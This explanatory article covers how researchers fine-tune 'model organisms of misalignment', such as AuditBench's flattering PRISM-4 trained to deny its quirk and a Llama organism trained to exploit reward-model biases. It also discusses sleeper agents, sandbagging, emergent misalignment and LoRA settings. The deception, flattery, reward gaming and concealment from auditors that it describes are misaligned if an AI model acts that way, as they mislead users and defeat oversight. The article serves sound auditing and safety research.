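# Fine-tuned model organisms of misalignment: fidelity to the base model and the stacking of adapters

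## What a misaligned test model is and how fine-tuning makes one

A model organism of misalignment, or "organism", is a language model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a known way so they can study the misbehaviour and test methods for finding or removing it. Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, such as deceiving users or underperforming on purpose. Researchers usually make an organism by fine-tuning, which means training a working language model further on a comparatively small set of examples.

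The term "model organism" comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists treat these animals as experimental tools, while philosophers ask how one organism comes to represent other systems. The AI version is closest to a mouse bred to develop a particular tumour, in that researchers choose the disease and still have to argue that it resembles the one patients get.

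For example, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a flattering chatbot for *AuditBench*, a public collection of models with hidden behaviours. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a downloadable chat model with about 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained it to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 that "always flatters the user in a sensible and appropriate way". They then trained it not to admit this. Suppose a user pastes in a mediocre cover letter. The model praises the applicant's clear thinking, and if the user asks outright whether it has a habit of flattering people, it denies it.

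Researchers build misaligned test models so that somebody knows what an audit should find. An auditor (a person or program that investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour) who finds nothing in an ordinary commercial chatbot cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the method missed it. Deception makes this problem worse. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by Anthropic researchers, argues that a model good at deceiving people will also evade their detection methods, so research has to begin with models whose deception the researchers designed themselves. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate. Anthropic later wrote that methods from the exercise informed its audits of production models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch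 an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on the company's own release checks.

Misaligned test models have uses besides auditing. A researcher can try a new training method for removing deception on a model known to deceive. Researchers can also vary the training, for instance how often it rewards the wrong behaviour, to map the conditions under which misbehaviour appears. The models also had a political purpose in the 2023 post, which argued that companies and governments will not accept burdensome precautions without evidence that the problem is real.

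However, a known answer is less reliable for grading auditors when the builder doesn't know the model's other quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues note that they did not remove any quirks Llama already had, so an auditor may report a genuine problem and still be marked wrong. Fine-tuning can also add quirks that nobody intended.

The reference point for that comparison is the organism's "base model", meaning the model it was made from, which is usually a finished chat model. Elsewhere in machine learning, "base model" often means a raw pretrained network that continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already been trained as an assistant before it was fine-tuned to flatter. The flattering model should therefore refuse dangerous requests and follow formatting instructions about as well as Llama Instruct does.

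### Worst-case, natural and constructed organisms

The properties a model organism needs depend on what it is for. Francis Rhys Ward sorts organisms by purpose in the 2026 post *Three types of model organism*.

A worst-case organism is a stress test. Password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, test methods for drawing out hidden abilities. Sleeper agents test whether safety training can remove a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called a trigger, switches it on (a model with a trigger is "backdoored"). These organisms must pose a problem at least as hard as the real one, but the behaviour itself can be silly. The reasoning is that a method that works on the harder case will also work on the real one.

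That reasoning requires grounds for believing that the organism is harder. One commenter on the post called it bad security thinking to hope so, and another wrote that organisms can show that a failure mode exists but never that one doesn't. Ward replied that hope is not enough and that the method requires good reason to believe the organism is harder. The flatterer shows how easily this condition can fail. Ward classifies the AuditBench models as worst-case, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that this one flatters in nearly every response. An auditor can therefore catch it easily by reading its replies, though it is a hard case for one who relies on confessions.

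To make a natural organism, a researcher changes training in a way that a real developer plausibly might, then watches what happens. One example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Another is rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor. The training process is the part that has to be realistic. The researcher doesn't choose the outcome, and finding no misbehaviour is also a result. Ward also counts models that skip part of normal training as natural organisms, because they too are meant to show what a training process does.

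With constructed organisms, the researcher instead tries as hard as possible to build the system that people worry about, by any route that works, including routes no company would use. Ward's examples include a model trained on a written specification for scheming (hiding its real aims in order to pursue them later) and models trained on false facts that give them a reason to fake good behaviour. A constructed organism must behave like the real system it stands for, because the researcher wants to learn that system's tendencies from it. But the real system does not exist yet, so the researcher cannot compare the two. Ward's partial remedy is to build the same organism through several independent training pipelines and put more trust in the tendencies that the resulting models share.

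Worst-case and constructed organisms are both trained directly for the property of interest, and one reader of the post could not see a clear difference between them. They differ in what the researcher infers from them, so the same model can be either. The flatterer is a worst-case organism if a researcher uses it to test an auditing tool, and a constructed one if the researcher uses it to study whether habitual flatterers also lie about other things. In the second case, it matters a good deal whether its flattery works like that of a model that picked up the habit in ordinary training.

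### Four demands that pull against each other

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, distinguishes three properties of a model organism: how severe its behaviour is, how realistic its training was, and how realistic the finished model's behaviour is. Anyone testing methods for removing a behaviour also has to consider how durable that behaviour is.

Strength is how reliably the implanted behaviour appears where it should. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) requires the organism to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out. Its rate must also exceed the untrained model's by more than 20 percentage points, even at the low end of a 95% confidence interval. The second condition matters for behaviours such as flattery, which ordinary chatbots also show.

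Fidelity is how closely the organism matches its base model in everything except the implanted behaviour. Low fidelity confounds experiments, because an auditing tool that flags a model trained to flatter may be detecting garbled text or lost skills rather than flattery. The implanted behaviour can be hard to separate from the rest. If a user asks for a one-word answer and the organism adds a compliment, it has failed to follow an instruction but has also done what it was trained to do. A commenter on the Arcadia Alignment note objected that worse instruction-following is to be expected from some organisms. Anyone scoring fidelity therefore has to decide first which behaviours belong to the trait.

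Durability is how well the behaviour survives further training that does not target it. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises the worry that organisms may be "shallow" in some way that real scheming would not be. If almost any extra training removes the flattery, then a sophisticated removal method's success on the flatterer is no evidence that the method is good. Durability matters less to an auditor who only asks questions. The builder still needs some, because concealment training, the later stage that makes the organism less likely to disclose its behaviour, is itself further training.

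The last demand is a realistic training route. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* lays out a scale of realism with four steps:

1. The model can misbehave if someone explicitly trains or prompts it to.
2. The behaviour emerges in a setup that makes it especially likely.
3. It emerges in roughly normal training.
4. It emerges even though the developers designed the training to discourage it.

A model fine-tuned to flatter proves that a chat model can flatter and deny doing so, but it doesn't indicate how likely such a model is to arise by accident.

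A builder can rarely have all of this at once. Training directly on examples produces a strong behaviour on demand, while a plausible pipeline may produce a weak one or none. The 2023 post uses this trade-off, treating the amount of artificial steering a behaviour needs as a rough measure of how far off the real failure is. To make a behaviour stronger or more durable, a builder may be tempted to train for longer or change more of the model, and every extra step could disturb something unrelated. The evidence is mixed on how much fidelity is lost in practice. A realistic training route is neither necessary nor sufficient for fidelity. A model can pass for a commercial product even though no company would train one that way, and a plausible training run can produce a model nobody would release.

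### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example texts and adjusts its weights to make those texts more probable. For a prompt x and a desired response y, it raises Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given everything before it. The examples can be conversations in which the assistant shows the target behaviour (transcript distillation) or invented documents that describe the model as having it (synthetic document fine-tuning).

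Preference training teaches a model from judgements of which replies are better or worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and trains the model to favour the preferred one, using a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, from *KTO* (2024), needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each reply, not pairs. It suits concealment training well because replies in which the flatterer confesses can be labelled undesirable, and rewritten versions without the confession desirable.

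These methods determine what the model learns from. A separate choice determines which numbers may change. Full-weight fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights. The common alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper substitute. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the result for a single weight matrix as

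W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is one of the base model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, and it stays frozen. Training changes only B, which has d rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and k columns. The builder chooses the rank r, a whole number much smaller than d or k, and the constant α, which scales BA. At rank 64, an α of 64 multiplies BA by one and an α of 128 doubles it. W is the matrix that the organism uses.

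The layer takes in a list of k numbers, which W₀ processes as before. A reduces the same list to r numbers, B expands those to d numbers, and the layer adds the scaled result to W₀'s output. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so BA is also zero and the organism is identical to its base model before the first training step. Any later difference between the two, wanted or unwanted, comes from the adapters.

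Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096 and a rank of 64, the rank that Sheshadri and colleagues used for the flatterer. A and B each hold 4096 × 64 = 262,144 numbers, so the adapter trains 524,288 in total. Full-weight fine-tuning would train all 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers in the matrix, so the adapter trains about 3% as many. For a d by d matrix and rank r, the share is 2r/d, so doubling the rank doubles it.

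Adding BA can change every entry of W₀, not just 3% of them, because BA is itself a 4096 by 4096 matrix. But the pattern of the change is restricted, since each row of BA must be a weighted sum of the same 64 rows of A. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a model to a new task needs only this kind of change. Their evidence came from ordinary language tasks, which are rather different from implanting a hidden behaviour while leaving everything else untouched.

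Much of LoRA's appeal is that it saves storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues put a full copy at 350 gigabytes and a small adapter at 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions therefore take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. This saving matters to a team that wants dozens of organisms from one base model. The team can also switch off an adapter to recover the base model, which serves as a convenient control.

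Adapters can also be combined by stacking or merging. Stacking means freezing an earlier adapter and training a new one on top of it. Merging means adding an adapter's weight change to the model's weights, or summing several adapters into one. Sheshadri and colleagues used both methods to make the flatterer. They froze the adapter that produced the flattery, trained a second one for the denial, and then summed the two.

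## Choosing the training data and the stage at which to install the behaviour

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 56 model organisms, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers taught Llama each behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents, and trained it to deny the behaviour with either supervised fine-tuning or KTO.

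### Learning from conversations

Transcript distillation starts with a model that will misbehave on request. Sheshadri and colleagues used a "helpful-only" Claude Sonnet, a version of Anthropic's model without the usual training to refuse. They gave it a hidden instruction to play PRISM-4 and display the quirk.

A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the conversations. It first wrote 3,000 scenarios for each behaviour. Some clearly call for the behaviour, and others are borderline cases where it should not appear, which help to distinguish the intended quirk from similar ones. Claude then turned each scenario into an opening message and a plan with three to five possible follow-ups, and played the user for two turns. Llama was trained on the transcripts, with the loss computed only on the assistant's messages, so that it learned to reply as PRISM-4 rather than imitate the users.

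An organism trained on these demonstrations alone could easily learn to show its quirk everywhere. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added 3,000 ordinary chats, in which the same helpful-only Claude answers opening messages from UltraChat, a public set of chatbot conversations. From these chats, the model with Russian sympathies learns to answer unrelated questions, such as one about pasta, without showing its quirk. The flattering model has less to learn from them, because it is meant to flatter in every conversation.

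The ordinary chats probably reduce fidelity too. Claude wrote the answers, so Llama learns to answer everyday questions the way Claude does, whereas a faithful organism would still answer them the way the original Llama does.

### Learning from documents

For synthetic document fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the quirk in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku expanded this into 40,000 documents for each behaviour. After training on them, Llama shows the behaviour when a system prompt identifies it as PRISM-4. The prompt gives only the model's name and developer.

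Both recipes trained a rank-64 adapter for one epoch (one pass through the data), with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of eight examples. But the datasets differ in size. If each document counts as one example, 6,000 transcripts give 750 weight updates and 40,000 documents give 5,000. Differences between the two kinds of organism may therefore come partly from the amount of training.

Nobody has established how many documents a behaviour needs. *Spillover Model Organisms*, a collection by the Hugging Face user cds-jb, contains 2,783 organisms built on Qwen3-14B, each trained on 48 documents. Their behaviours are narrow, such as classifying the octopus as a mammal, and the collection is for measuring how far the effects of narrow training spread. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports good results with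 about 9,600 longer documents. For the same total amount of training, three passes through fewer documents often changed behaviour more than one pass through many.

Variety is hard to get from a model that writes thousands of documents. Apollo Research once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its synthetic data, and an organism trained on those documents might have learned the repeated name. Its researchers responded by listing names and phrases to avoid and by putting randomly generated names into the writing instructions.

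Mixing ordinary text with the invented documents serves the same purpose as mixing in ordinary chats. The standard recipe adds as much web text as invented text, so that the model does not bring up the implanted facts in unrelated conversations. Apollo Research dropped the web text in some experiments because its models could recite the facts when asked but ignored them in the tests that mattered. A builder who wants the behaviour to appear more often may therefore have to leave out ordinary text that protects the model's other behaviour.

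### Scoring the strength of the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues checked that the training had worked by reusing the pipeline that had written the transcripts, but asking only for scenarios in which the behaviour should appear. They ran 50 scenarios on each organism, and a grading model scored each conversation from 0 to 10. They measured an organism's strength as the share of its 50 conversations that scored at least 5. Every organism showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained Llama, even after concealment training.

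With 50 scenarios, a measured strength of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between organisms mean little. The scenarios also come from the same pipeline as the training conversations, which makes the test fairly easy for organisms that learned from transcripts. Because every scenario calls for the behaviour, the test does not penalise an organism for showing its quirk at the wrong moments.

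A strength score can also fail to reveal mistakes in the data. The builders made data for the concealment stage by having Claude press the instructed model to confess, and they mixed in 1,000 demonstrations of the quirk so that the organism would not lose it. In about 11% of the KTO training pairs, the reply labelled desirable was a message from the user, so the organisms learned to write the user's next message after finishing an answer.

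Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this only when they scanned 11,060 transcripts of auditing sessions for unplanned behaviour. A fifth of the transcripts contained invented user messages, nearly all of them from KTO organisms. In the worst organism, a targeted test flagged 66.3% of responses. After they corrected the data and retrained, the test flagged 0.6%, all of them false alarms. An auditor could have picked out the faulty organisms without learning anything about their hidden behaviours.

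### Prompt distillation

Llama learned to flatter without the instruction that had made Claude flatter. This technique is called prompt distillation. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, describe it as prompting a model to display the desired traits, then fine-tuning on its replies with a different prompt or none.

Let s be the instruction and x the user's message. The builder samples a reply y from a teacher model's distribution P_teacher(y | s, x), then trains the organism to minimise

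−log P(y | x)

The second expression does not include the instruction s, so the organism can make such replies probable only if its weights now have the effect that the instruction had on the teacher.

With a teacher model, the builder can write one sentence of instruction instead of thousands of examples by hand. However, the organism learns from what the teacher wrote, which may differ from what the builder asked for. The teacher can ignore the instruction, or follow it and add a second trait. For example, a request for flattery might also produce longer replies or more agreement with the user's mistakes. Riché and Warncke, who taught Qwen2.5 models traits in pairs, list correlated traits among the caveats to their experiments.

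Training on transcripts also instils the rest of the instruction used to generate them. AuditBench instructed Claude to deny having a quirk and to offer innocent explanations if a user noticed it. Most of the organisms trained on the resulting transcripts did not reliably confess, even before concealment training. The organisms trained on documents confessed frequently, although the instructions for writing those documents also described PRISM-4 as denying its quirk. Demonstrating denial in transcripts seems to have instilled it more effectively than describing it in documents.

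### Documents followed by preference training

A builder can demonstrate a habit such as flattery directly. An objective is harder to implant because it should also guide the model in situations that the training never covered. The objective of the organism in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game was to get high scores from the reward model, the automatic scorer that stands in for human raters during reinforcement learning from human feedback, even where people would dislike the result.

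Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the organism from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They first taught Llama about biases it could exploit by training it on the original exercise's documents, which describe a fictional Oxford study that found 52 biases in reward models. For instance, recipes supposedly score higher if they include chocolate, and health advice scores lower if it recommends seeing a doctor. The original exercise then used supervised training and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning needs complex infrastructure, so the replication used DPO instead.

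The preference pairs came from a form of prompt distillation in which the document-trained Llama was its own teacher. For each UltraChat prompt, the builders sampled six replies. They sampled four with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score and an opening line that started Llama planning how to do it, and two with neither. The builders then removed the planning, and a grading model counted the biases that each reply had a chance to exploit and did exploit. The two highest-scoring replies were used as the preferred replies and the two lowest-scoring as the rejected ones.

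For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log (P(y⁺|x) / P₀(y⁺|x)) − log (P(y⁻|x) / P₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

P is the model being trained, P₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Features that the two replies share largely cancel out.

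To test whether Llama had learned a general objective or only a set of specific behaviours, the builders held out five biases. They removed every preference example in which one of the five could have applied or did apply, and trained on the other 46 biases. Llama had already been trained on documents describing the held-out biases, so they were new only to the DPO stage. If the organism exploits them anyway, it has learned a general tendency to exploit such biases and applies it to those described only in the documents.

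DPO raised the model's exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring replies also raised exploitation of the trained biases, but it lowered exploitation of the held-out ones below the level that training on the documents alone had produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter was to blame. If the chocolate bias is held out and the grader fails to detect that a reply contains a recipe, a recipe without chocolate stays in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning trains Llama to imitate the whole reply, so Llama learns to leave chocolate out. With DPO, the rejected reply probably has no chocolate either, so the missing chocolate has little effect on the loss. The preferred reply differs from the rejected one by exploiting more of the other biases.

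They offer this only as a possible explanation. If it is right, supervised training might work with a better filter. The experiment would then be good evidence that DPO tolerates this kind of dirty data, but weak evidence that it implants objectives better in general.

It is also unclear how general the objective became. In another test, the builders gave the model news articles, one of which revealed a reward-model preference that was not in the training documents, and checked whether the model acted on it. In the original organism, built on Claude Haiku, the tendency to favour such preferences over those attributed to other judges, such as an academic reviewer, grew by 11 percentage points during training. In the Llama replication it grew only slightly, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The replication therefore exploits biases covered in its training, but it has not clearly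 learned to please whatever reward model is described to it.

### Before or after chat training

All the organisms above started from a model that had already finished its chat training. This is convenient because the developer has done the expensive part and the builder only adds a short stage at the end. But it also means that the last long texts an organism is trained on may be documents, which look nothing like chats.

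Apollo Research found that models trained in this order sometimes start a reply normally but, instead of stopping, trail off into random words or something resembling a web page. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did this at rates of 2% to 10%, while Kimi K2.5 almost never did. The researchers suspected that the model was forgetting the marker that ends a reply, but adding that marker to the documents did not fix the problem. They also checked for wider damage with two standard benchmarks, IFEval for following instructions and MMLU-Pro for knowledge and reasoning, and found that performance had dropped.

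The commenter, Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, recommended instead training a raw pretrained model on the documents and doing the chat training afterwards. O'Brien reported that a Nemotron 3 model with about 120 billion weights, trained this way, acted on the documents' content and was as capable as a version not trained on them, and promised a paper.

A paper from September 2026 fits the description. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, set out to confine bad behaviour to one marked context, so they were working on a defence and not on an organism, but the pipeline serves either purpose. It has three stages:

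1. Full-weight training of the raw Nemotron model on 300 million tokens of invented documents and 300 million tokens of text it had already seen in pretraining. The documents show AI systems misbehaving in a special mode, marked by a made-up word, and behaving well outside it.
2. Chat training on 200,000 conversations, none of which mention the special mode.
3. Fine-tuning on 18,447 conversations of narrowly harmful advice, with a system prompt that places the model in the special mode.

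The effect of the documents persisted through the chat training. Outside the special mode, the finished model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a control that had the same prompts in the third stage but had not been trained on the documents. The models trained with and without the documents had similar scores on most of eight capability benchmarks.

That supports O'Brien's claim, within limits. The control was trained on the same 200,000 chats, whereas NVIDIA's chat version of Nemotron was trained on 7 million reasoning samples. The documents did no obvious harm, but the resulting model may not be as good an assistant as NVIDIA's. A builder measuring fidelity would have to compare the organism with the home-made control. The misbehaviour also came from the third stage, after chat training, and before that stage the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary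 prompts. The paper shows that knowledge can survive chat training, but not whether an implanted misbehaviour would.

Including old pretraining text in the first stage may matter as much as the order. Machine learning researchers call this replay and use it to stop a model from forgetting what it knew. O'Brien has been surprised by how often safety researchers leave it out and then struggle with incoherent models. Exact replay is difficult when a model's training data is secret, but O'Brien thinks ordinary web text is a reasonable substitute.

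O'Brien and colleagues also found that documents quoting an AI misbehaving worked better than documents describing the misbehaviour in the abstract. The abstract collection was about half the size, so the model saw each abstract document roughly twice as often, and this repetition may explain part of the gap. The effect peaked at 300 million tokens of documents and was weaker at 1.8 billion, where the rate of risky advice rose from 26% to 38%. Settings that worked on the 120-billion-parameter model did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

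### What speaks for each recipe

Transcripts are the natural choice for a behaviour that appears in conversation and that another model can act out. They keep the organism in the chat format throughout, need only a few thousand examples, and can show where the behaviour should stop. They also produce organisms that are harder to audit. But the organism learns the other model's manner along with the behaviour.

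Documents suit behaviours that depend on a model's beliefs about itself or the world. They can supply a whole background, such as the Oxford study, that would be awkward to convey through sample chats. But the background can leak, which leaves an auditor little need for a sophisticated tool. When Arcadia Alignment gave one of AuditBench's document-trained organisms the prompt "Imagine a world", the organism replied with a passage about PRISM-4's opaque answers.

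Adding DPO makes sense when the builder wants an objective that shows up in many different behaviours and can hold some of them out as a test. It requires a reliable grader, and the replication's trouble with supervised training suggests that the result can depend heavily on the grader.

Installing the behaviour before chat training best resembles how a commercial model might acquire it, and the chat training may then repair what training on the documents disturbed. But this order takes much more compute, because a builder has to repeat the chat training for every organism. One full run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 690 chip-hours on 64 NVIDIA GH200s, so a collection the size of AuditBench would need nearly 39,000. That may be worthwhile for a single organism that many researchers will study closely, but for a large collection, training a finished chat model is still the practical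 option.

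## Setting the adapter: why low-rank training can cost coherence

Builders who fine-tune a finished chat model usually train a LoRA adapter. Confining a behaviour to a few directions can make it spill over into everything else the model does, but when an organism rambles or answers the wrong question, most of the experiments suggest other causes. Too high a learning rate can ruin a model even at a high rank, and training on answers written by another model can damage it even when all the weights are trained.

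### How a small adapter can spill over

A rank-1 adapter is the easiest case to follow. B is then a single column b, A is a single row a, and for an input x the adapter adds

α (a · x) b

to the layer's output. The product a · x is one number, which measures how far the input points along a. The adapter can therefore only push the output along b, harder, more gently or in reverse. Suppose training has settled on an a that picks up users presenting their own work and a b that leads to praise. If a question about train times happens to point partly along a, it gets a push towards praise as well. An adapter of rank r has r such pairs, so training can use one pair to cancel another where the behaviour doesn't belong.

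The same algebra also supports the opposite guess, that low-rank training might preserve coherence because a small adapter, though cruder, changes less of the matrix's behavior. The adapter has no effect on an input at right angles to every row of A. For a matrix that takes in 4,096 numbers, a rank-64 adapter leaves the response to 4,032 independent directions unchanged, whereas full-weight training can change the response to all 4,096.

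The best evidence that LoRA's crudeness matters comes from inside the weights. Any weight matrix breaks down into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output, each with a strength (the singular value decomposition). Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared these directions before and after training. Full-weight training mostly kept the strong directions the model already had. LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the old ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction y in the trained matrix is an intruder if

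maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the original directions and ε is a chosen threshold. Llama 2 7B had intruders at ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2048 in a model trained on mathematics.

To find out whether intruders do harm, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing them to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting (the model's loss of skill at predicting ordinary text) and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made the forgetting worse. A builder could try the same repair on an organism, though the experiment did not test whether an implanted behaviour would remain afterwards.

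### Low rank against full-weight training

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that full-weight training harmed a model's unrelated abilities more than low-rank training did, which suggests that low rank is not the main cause of lost coherence. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming or mathematics and then tested it on unrelated commonsense and school science questions. After training on programming questions and answers, the full-weight model averaged 0.414 on the unrelated tests, and the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 0.509. Models trained at lower ranks generally forgot less than those trained at higher ranks.

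Adapters forget less partly because they learn less, and a model that learns less also changes less. The rank-64 adapter scored 0.417 on programming problems after four passes through the data, while full-weight training reached 0.497 after eight. But a rank-256 adapter matched the full-weight model at programming and still forgot less. In mathematics the advantage nearly vanished. After sixteen passes, the rank-256 adapter scored 0.567 on the unrelated tests and the full-weight model scored 0.559. Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that adapters forgot less than full-weight training at equal skill.

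Fine-tuning with LoRA still causes forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA improved performance on the new task but substantially reduced it on earlier tasks. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model recovered roughly 4 percentage points.

These results are better evidence about knowledge than about coherence. Biderman and colleagues used multiple-choice tests scored by the probability the model gave each answer, so a model could pass them and still ramble when asked to write. They also tested free writing. After training on a broad mixture of conversations and other tasks, LoRA matched full-weight training in chat quality, even at lower ranks. For the models trained on programming, they sampled 50 solutions to each problem and counted how many were different. Both kinds of training reduced the variety, full-weight training more than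 LoRA.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA learned as well as full-weight training on datasets of the size people normally use for fine-tuning, provided the adapters covered all the layers and did not run out of capacity. The study compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full-weight training and searched separately for the best learning rate each time. This is evidence against a second version of the worry, that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the behaviour.

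The company's rules of thumb are that memorising text takes about one bit per token and that a network can store about two bits per parameter after long training. Memorising 6,000 training conversations that average 1,000 tokens each would then take about 6 million bits. A rank-64 adapter on all layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 175 million parameters, enough for 350 million bits. Even a rank-1 adapter on all layers, with 3 million parameters, would have just about enough capacity. The builder also doesn't need the model to memorise every word, so if an organism of this kind is incoherent, limited capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

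However, Thinking Machines measured how well the models learned, not how much of their earlier behaviour they kept. Two training methods can reach the same loss on the new data but affect the rest of the model differently.

### The scaling factor and the learning rate

The multiplier α/r can look alarming on paper. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained one chat model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with two kinds of adapter: rank 1 with an α of 256, and rank 32 with an α of 64. Some training software also offers rank-stabilised scaling, which divides α by the square root of r instead of r. The multipliers come out as follows:

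- Rank 1, α = 256: 256/1 = 256
- Rank 32, α = 64: 64/32 = 2
- Rank 32, α = 64, rank-stabilised: 64/√32 ≈ 11.3

It would be wrong to conclude that the first adapter changes the weights 128 times as much as the second. BA is a sum of r terms, one for each pair of directions, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines showed that the expected size of the first update is therefore the same at every rank. With the usual Adam optimiser and the same random start for A, it depends on α multiplied by the learning rate. Rao and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the rank-1 adapter and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the rank-32 one, which gives

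(256 × 2 × 10⁻⁵) / (64 × 1 × 10⁻⁵) = 8

So the rank-1 adapter's matrix starts out changing about eight times as fast as a rank-32 adapter's, not 128 times. The rank-1 setup also adapts only one matrix, while the rank-32 setup adapts matrices throughout the model.

Rank-stabilised scaling removes this protection. At rank 32, it makes the first update √32 (about 5.7) times larger. A builder who switches it on without lowering the learning rate is in effect training the model more aggressively, and may then mistake the result for an effect of rank.

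The learning rate can wreck a model by itself. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma 3 1B on mathematics at a fixed rank of 128 and a fixed multiplier of 1. With 64 examples per batch, changing only the learning rate had this effect:

| Learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% |
| 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% |
| 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 13.3% |
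| 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.5% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.0% |

Raising the learning rate to ten times its best value reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy collapses at lower learning rates when batches are smaller, and with 16 examples per batch it had already fallen to 1.5% at 2 × 10⁻³. AuditBench used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, far below the rates at which accuracy collapsed here, but it used batches of eight and a model about 70 times larger, so the collapse may happen at a different rate.

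This experiment measured the skill the training was meant to teach. Damage to other skills can start earlier and go unnoticed. When Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate for RoBERTa, a small older language model, higher rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but no significant relationship with accuracy on the trained task. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full-weight training. The builder of a model organism could likewise see a good strength score and not realize that the learning rate was too high.

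*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* reports that smaller learning rates substantially reduced the loss of general ability while keeping performance on the target task similar, although they did not eliminate the loss in every case.

A small multiplier isn't automatically safer, however. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared a fixed α of 8 with an α of twice the rank. The models learned the target task equally well with either setting, but those with the fixed α had more intruders and forgot more. Biderman and colleagues found that, at rank 256, trying to make up for a low α with a high learning rate made training unstable and often gave worse results. They recommend an α of twice the rank, which fixes the multiplier at 2.

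Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full-weight training can also make the comparison unfair. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full-weight training across 14 Llama and Qwen models. If a builder uses a good LoRA rate for a full-weight run, the high rate may badly damage the organism, regardless of how many weights were trained.

### Emergent misalignment and the coherence judge

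In the experiments so far, models learned ordinary skills. The closest evidence on model organisms of misalignment comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and some of them then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The most strongly misaligned of their open models, a version of Qwen-Coder-32B, was awkward to study because it gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time.

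Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replaced the code with harmful advice in plain English about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Their best organisms gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and the share of coherent answers rose from 67% to 99%. The older model was trained with LoRA too, according to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a post by two of the original researchers. Low-rank training is therefore compatible with both results. Turner and colleagues also used ordinary Qwen chat models instead of the coding version, but the change of data is the more obvious explanation for the gain in coherence.

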